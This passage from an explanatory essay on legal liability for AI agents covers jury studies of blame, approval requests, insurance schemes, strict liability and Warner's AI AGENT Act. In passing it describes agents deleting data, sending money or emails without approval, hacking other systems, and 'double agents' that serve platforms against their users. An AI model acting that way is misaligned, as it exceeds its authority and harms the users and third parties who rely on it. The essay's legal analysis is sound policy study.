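| Make money, without saying how | 49.7 | 73.7 |
| Neither; the AI chose the goal and the method | 49.4 | 73.2 |

In another experiment, the story included a developer that had released the AI without testing its security. People's ratings of the user fell, even though the story now also said the user had left the AI unsupervised. Their ratings of the AI hardly changed. A user who appears in court alone may therefore seem more at fault than one who appears alongside the developer. But these stories involve a serious crime, and people may judge an ordinary mistake differently.

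When people blame an AI, courts face a problem because the AI can't pay damages. In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) had 199 US adults act as jurors in two of four cases, one of which involved an AI system that deleted business data. Participants divided the fault between the victim, the user, the AI and the company that deployed it. About 36% assigned some fault to the AI in at least one case. The researchers then explained that an AI is not a legal person and asked everyone to divide the fault again.

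One participant first assigned 10% to the victim, 40% to the company, 35% to the user and 15% to the AI. After the explanation, the participant assigned 25% to the victim, 30% to the company, 45% to the user and nothing to the AI. If the victim had lost $100,000, a court that deducted the victim's share would award $75,000. Under the first set of shares, it would have awarded $90,000 if the company had taken on the AI's 15%.

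Of the 97 answers that had assigned some blame to the AI, 73% ended up giving a larger share to the victim, the user or both. That figure includes answers that only scaled up the other three shares in proportion, as American law often does when one party can't pay. Only 27% went beyond proportional scaling. Even some of those changes may be ordinary inconsistency, because the study had no group that divided the fault twice without learning anything new.

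### Does an approval click shift the blame?

Neither study compares a user who clicked "approve" with one who never saw a request. In the closest study, *Don't blame me* (2026), 274 people supervised a simulated drone through ten critical situations, with decision support that could be wrong. The type of support did not affect how responsible they considered the AI or its developer. But the participants were judging incidents they had supervised themselves, and a jury might judge them differently.

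Carro and Lagnado's results suggest that people would blame a user more if the user had approved the agent's action, since approving an action means accepting the agent's method. The increase may be smaller than if the user had proposed the method. Nguyen and colleagues relate their findings to the "moral crumple zone", researcher Madeleine Elish's term for placing too much responsibility on the nearest human operator.

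Legally, an approval is evidence that the user authorised the action, even if she missed the danger, as most of Anthropic's testers did. Researchers could test how approval affects blame by giving jurors three versions of the same deletion case. In the first, the user approves a clear request, in the second she approves the fiftieth request of the day, and in the third the agent never asks.

### One mistake under six rules

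Suppose an agent sends $2,000 from a customer's US bank account to the wrong person without asking, and the customer gets $200 back. The table shows who would bear the remaining $1,800 under current law and five proposals. The insurance premium is based on the assumptions that one transfer in 200 goes wrong and that the insurer adds 30% for costs and profit.

| Rule | Cost to the customer | Who else pays |
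|---|---|---|
| Current debit rules | $1,800 | The agent's provider, if it broke its contract |
| The transfer counts as unauthorised because nobody approved it | At most $50 if reported promptly | The bank |
| Losses from agents' mistakes have a $50 cap | $50 | The bank |
| The provider is strictly liable | Nothing | The provider |
| The provider owes duties of loyalty and care | $1,800, unless the customer proves a breach and has a right to sue | The provider, after a successful claim |
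| The customer has full insurance | A premium of $11.70 on every transfer | The insurer |

### Unapproved actions as unauthorised actions

A legislature could presume that nobody has authorised an irreversible action unless they approved that particular action. Banks and providers would then have a strong reason to ask before large transfers. A customer could still approve regular payments in advance, such as rent to a named landlord.

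The main danger is that providers would protect themselves by asking users to approve every action. Users would then read the requests less carefully, and if they carelessly approved a harmful action, they would bear the loss instead of the provider.

The presumption could also harm people who did nothing wrong. If an agent emails a builder to accept a quote, the builder may order materials before learning that the customer never approved the message. The presumption is therefore fairer between a user and her bank or provider than between a user and a stranger. It also does little for deletions, because calling a deletion unauthorised does not restore the files. The law would also have to specify who pays for the loss.

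### A cap on users' losses

If the law capped users' losses, banks would pay for most mistaken payments and probably pass the cost on to all their customers. Banks would then have a reason to detect unusual payments by agents, as they already do with stolen cards. Customers would have less reason to be careful, and some might blame an agent for a purchase they made themselves and regretted.

Records of the user's consent, such as those that Google's Agent Payments Protocol would keep, could help banks reject false claims. But Hua, Peng and colleagues (2026) point out in *Quantifying Trust* that a user who is absent during the purchase approves only a general statement of what the agent may buy. People can disagree about what such a statement allows. For example, an agent told to "book a good hotel in New York" might choose a far more expensive room than its user expected (Davis Wright Tremaine,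 2026).

A cap suits payments because the bank knows how much money left the account. It would be much harder to apply to a leaked secret or a lost photograph.

### Strict liability

At a hearing on 30 September 2026, Georgetown law professor Paul Ohm urged Congress to make AI developers strictly liable, so that claimants would not have to prove carelessness, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026). Senator Josh Hawley, who chaired the hearing, plans a weaker bill in response to incidents in which agents hacked other systems. It would make AI companies liable for reckless design and users liable for reckless deployment. Recklessness usually means ignoring a serious known risk, so an ordinary error that sends money to the wrong account would probably not qualify.

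The *AI LEAD Act*, a U.S. Senate bill, has separate provisions on developer and deployer liability. It also targets unconscionable limits on liability, which could help a customer whose contract caps her claim at a year's subscription fees.

The classic argument for strict liability is that a manufacturer can insure against accidents and spread the cost. Nguyen and colleagues quote a 1944 opinion by Justice Roger Traynor of California, who wrote that the risk could be "distributed among the public as a cost of doing business". They also compare an AI system to an employee. In one Pennsylvania case, a jury assigned 19% of the fault to an employee and 45% to the employer, and the court held the employer responsible for the combined 64%. If courts treated an AI's share the same way, none of it would fall on the victim or user.

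Nguyen and colleagues suggest a narrower reform, joint and several liability for anyone who deploys or uses generative AI without reasonable care. The victim could then recover the full award from any one of them, even if another was bankrupt. The way jurors divide fault between the user and the company would matter less, but a court could still deduct any share they gave the victim. The reform could be harsh on individuals. A man found 1% at fault for his agent's mistake might have to pay 99% of the victim's loss because the company had no money left.

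Strict liability for deployers creates a similar problem, because a private person who runs an agent on a laptop is a deployer too. Strict liability for developers avoids this, but it could discourage people from releasing free agents such as OpenClaw, which bring in no subscription fees to cover claims. Courts would still have to decide what counts as a mistake when the instructions were vague.

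### Duties of loyalty and the AI AGENT Act

Senator Mark Warner's AI AGENT Act would write an agent's duty of loyalty to its user into federal law. Warner introduced the bill on 21 July 2026 as S. 5051, and the Senate referred it to its commerce committee, according to the U.S. Senate's *AI AGENT Act of 2026* (2026). The bill appears to have made no progress since, and will lapse unless Congress passes it by early January 2027.

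The bill is mainly about competition. It would require large online platforms to admit agents that customers choose, on the same terms as the customers themselves. Tech Policy Press' *Senator Warner Makes a First Foray Into Agentic AI Regulation* explains that the bill also targets "double agents", assistants that work for a platform against the user's interests. For instance, if an Amazon customer shopped through Alexa, Amazon would have to ensure that Alexa served her interests.

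The June discussion draft of the *AI AGENT Act of 2026* (Office of Senator Mark Warner, 2026) shows how such a law could use public judgments. It would prohibit an agent from acting in ways "inconsistent with the directions or reasonable expectations of the user". It would also require the care of an ordinarily prudent person and prohibit actions that will cause reasonably foreseeable harm. Polls and experiments could help establish what users reasonably expect, such as a preview before the agent sends an important email.

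Providers could not avoid these duties through their terms of service or "any form of user consent", so a click on "approve" would not excuse a disloyal agent. The agent would also have to keep records of its actions and show them to the user on request, which would help someone trying to prove what went wrong.

Even so, the draft would do little for a customer who has lost $1,800. Users could complain to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), but the draft gives them no right to sue. The FTC could fine a provider for each user affected, but a provider is responsible for an agent's breaches only when they form "a pattern or practice", so one mistaken transfer might not count.

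According to Davis Wright Tremaine, the version that Warner introduced also does not specify when an agent can legally bind its user or how to divide losses when an agent acts without authority.

### Insurance and guarantees

*Quantifying Trust*, by Hua and colleagues, proposes guarantees under an Agentic Risk Standard, which Lichtenberg covered in Fortune in April. Chandler Fang, one of the researchers and the founder of the startup T54 Labs, told Lichtenberg that the financial system can currently only pass all liability back to a human. T54 Labs publishes the standard and so has an interest in its adoption.

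In the researchers' example, a user called Andy asks an agent to exchange $10 for Canadian dollars. A neutral account holds the agent's $2 fee until someone verifies the result. Andy pays an underwriter a 20-cent premium, and the agent's provider deposits $1 as collateral. If the exchange fails in a way the policy covers, the provider can lose its collateral and the underwriter reimburses Andy up to the policy limit. If Andy declines the insurance or the provider refuses to post collateral, he can still go ahead but bears any loss in full.

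In a simulation of the system, the researchers set the premium as follows:

premium = estimated chance of failure × (amount at risk − collateral) × (1 + margin)

In a simulation of 5,000 jobs with an average failure rate of 15%, users bought cover for 44.6% of jobs when the premium included no margin. Their losses fell by 61%, but the underwriter became insolvent. When a margin doubled the premium, users bought cover for only 12.6% of jobs and their losses fell by 24%.

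These figures overstate the benefit to users because they exclude premiums from losses. Someone who pays $12 to avoid an average loss of $9 gains security but is $3 poorer on average.

Compulsory insurance would remove the gap left by people who decline cover. It would also reward safer providers if insurers charged them less. But insurers need to know how often agents fail in ordinary use, and the available evidence doesn't show this. Overestimating the risk would make people pay too much for safe tasks, while underestimating it could leave insurers unable to pay claims. Hua and colleagues also see estimating risk as the main obstacle. They focus on financial losses because there is no agreed price for harms such as a loss of privacy.

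### Should the law follow public refusals?

The argument for following public refusals is based on reliance and consent. Someone who reasonably assumes that an agent will ask before transferring her money has not agreed to the risk of an unapproved transfer. The provider knows how the agent works and can correct her assumption, while she may discover her mistake only after the money has gone. Requiring approval would also respect people who simply want to decide for themselves how to spend their money.

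The opposite view is that using these judgments could turn mistaken fears into lasting legal rules. If the law required approval for small, refundable purchases, for example, people would spend time on checks that save them very little. Approval requirements could also make users responsible for requests they barely read. Poll results also depend heavily on wording, so lawmakers could find polls to support very different rules.

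The public's refusal to delegate a task is a better reason for a default setting than for a ban. By default, an agent could ask before making payments, and anyone who wanted automatic grocery orders could turn that setting off. If the public's fears were mistaken, the default would be only a small inconvenience to other users. But it would protect nobody if providers pressed every new customer to turn it off, so a court should ask whether the user understood the choice.

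A majority's refusal to delegate a task also does not show how to divide a loss. Most people may want an agent to ask before sending an email, but a court cannot infer from that whether the user, the provider or the recipient should pay when the agent sends one without asking.

### Reversibility and the cheapest precaution

In 1970 the legal scholar Guido Calabresi proposed placing the cost of accidents on the "cheapest cost avoider", the party who could prevent them at the lowest cost. For AI agents, liability could also depend on how easily a mistake can be undone. Users would handle mistakes they can easily undo, such as an order for the wrong shoes, which they can return. When a mistake is hard to undo, the loss would fall on whoever could have prevented it most cheaply.

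Who should bear the loss from a misdirected payment depends on the error. If the user typed the wrong account number, she could have prevented the loss by checking it. If she gave the right number and the agent changed it, the provider should pay. A bank might share the loss if it could easily have noticed that the recipient's name did not match the account.

With emails, a user often knows things the agent doesn't, so reading a preview may be the easiest precaution. But if the provider didn't offer a preview, it should bear the loss from an important message. For example, if the email made a contract with a builder who reasonably relied on it, the builder could keep the contract and the user could recover her loss from the provider.

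When an agent deletes data, the provider can often prevent a permanent loss by keeping a copy for 30 days. The provider should usually pay for the loss if it kept no copy. The user should bear the loss if she understood a warning and chose to erase the copy too.

An approval should shift the loss to the user only if it gave her a real chance to prevent the mistake. The approval request should have shown clearly what would happen, and the agent should not have sent it among dozens of trivial ones. Providers can insert harmless test errors to find out how often people notice them. If most users miss these errors, the provider can probably improve the request more easily than thousands of users can become more attentive.

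This approach would be expensive for small losses, since arguing over who could have prevented a $60 mistake may cost more than $60. A fixed cap is more practical for those payments. It can also be unclear when the agent acts whether the action can be undone, because a refund may depend on a shop's policy and a backup may turn out to be damaged. Courts should therefore judge each party's precautions by what that party could have known at the time.

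The cost of precautions is also the wrong measure for some refusals. A man who does not want software to write to his grieving friend may lose no money if it does, so he would have little to claim. A rule limiting the agent's authority would protect him better. If the agent needed explicit permission to send personal messages, he could insist on writing them himself without having to show that the agent would do any harm.
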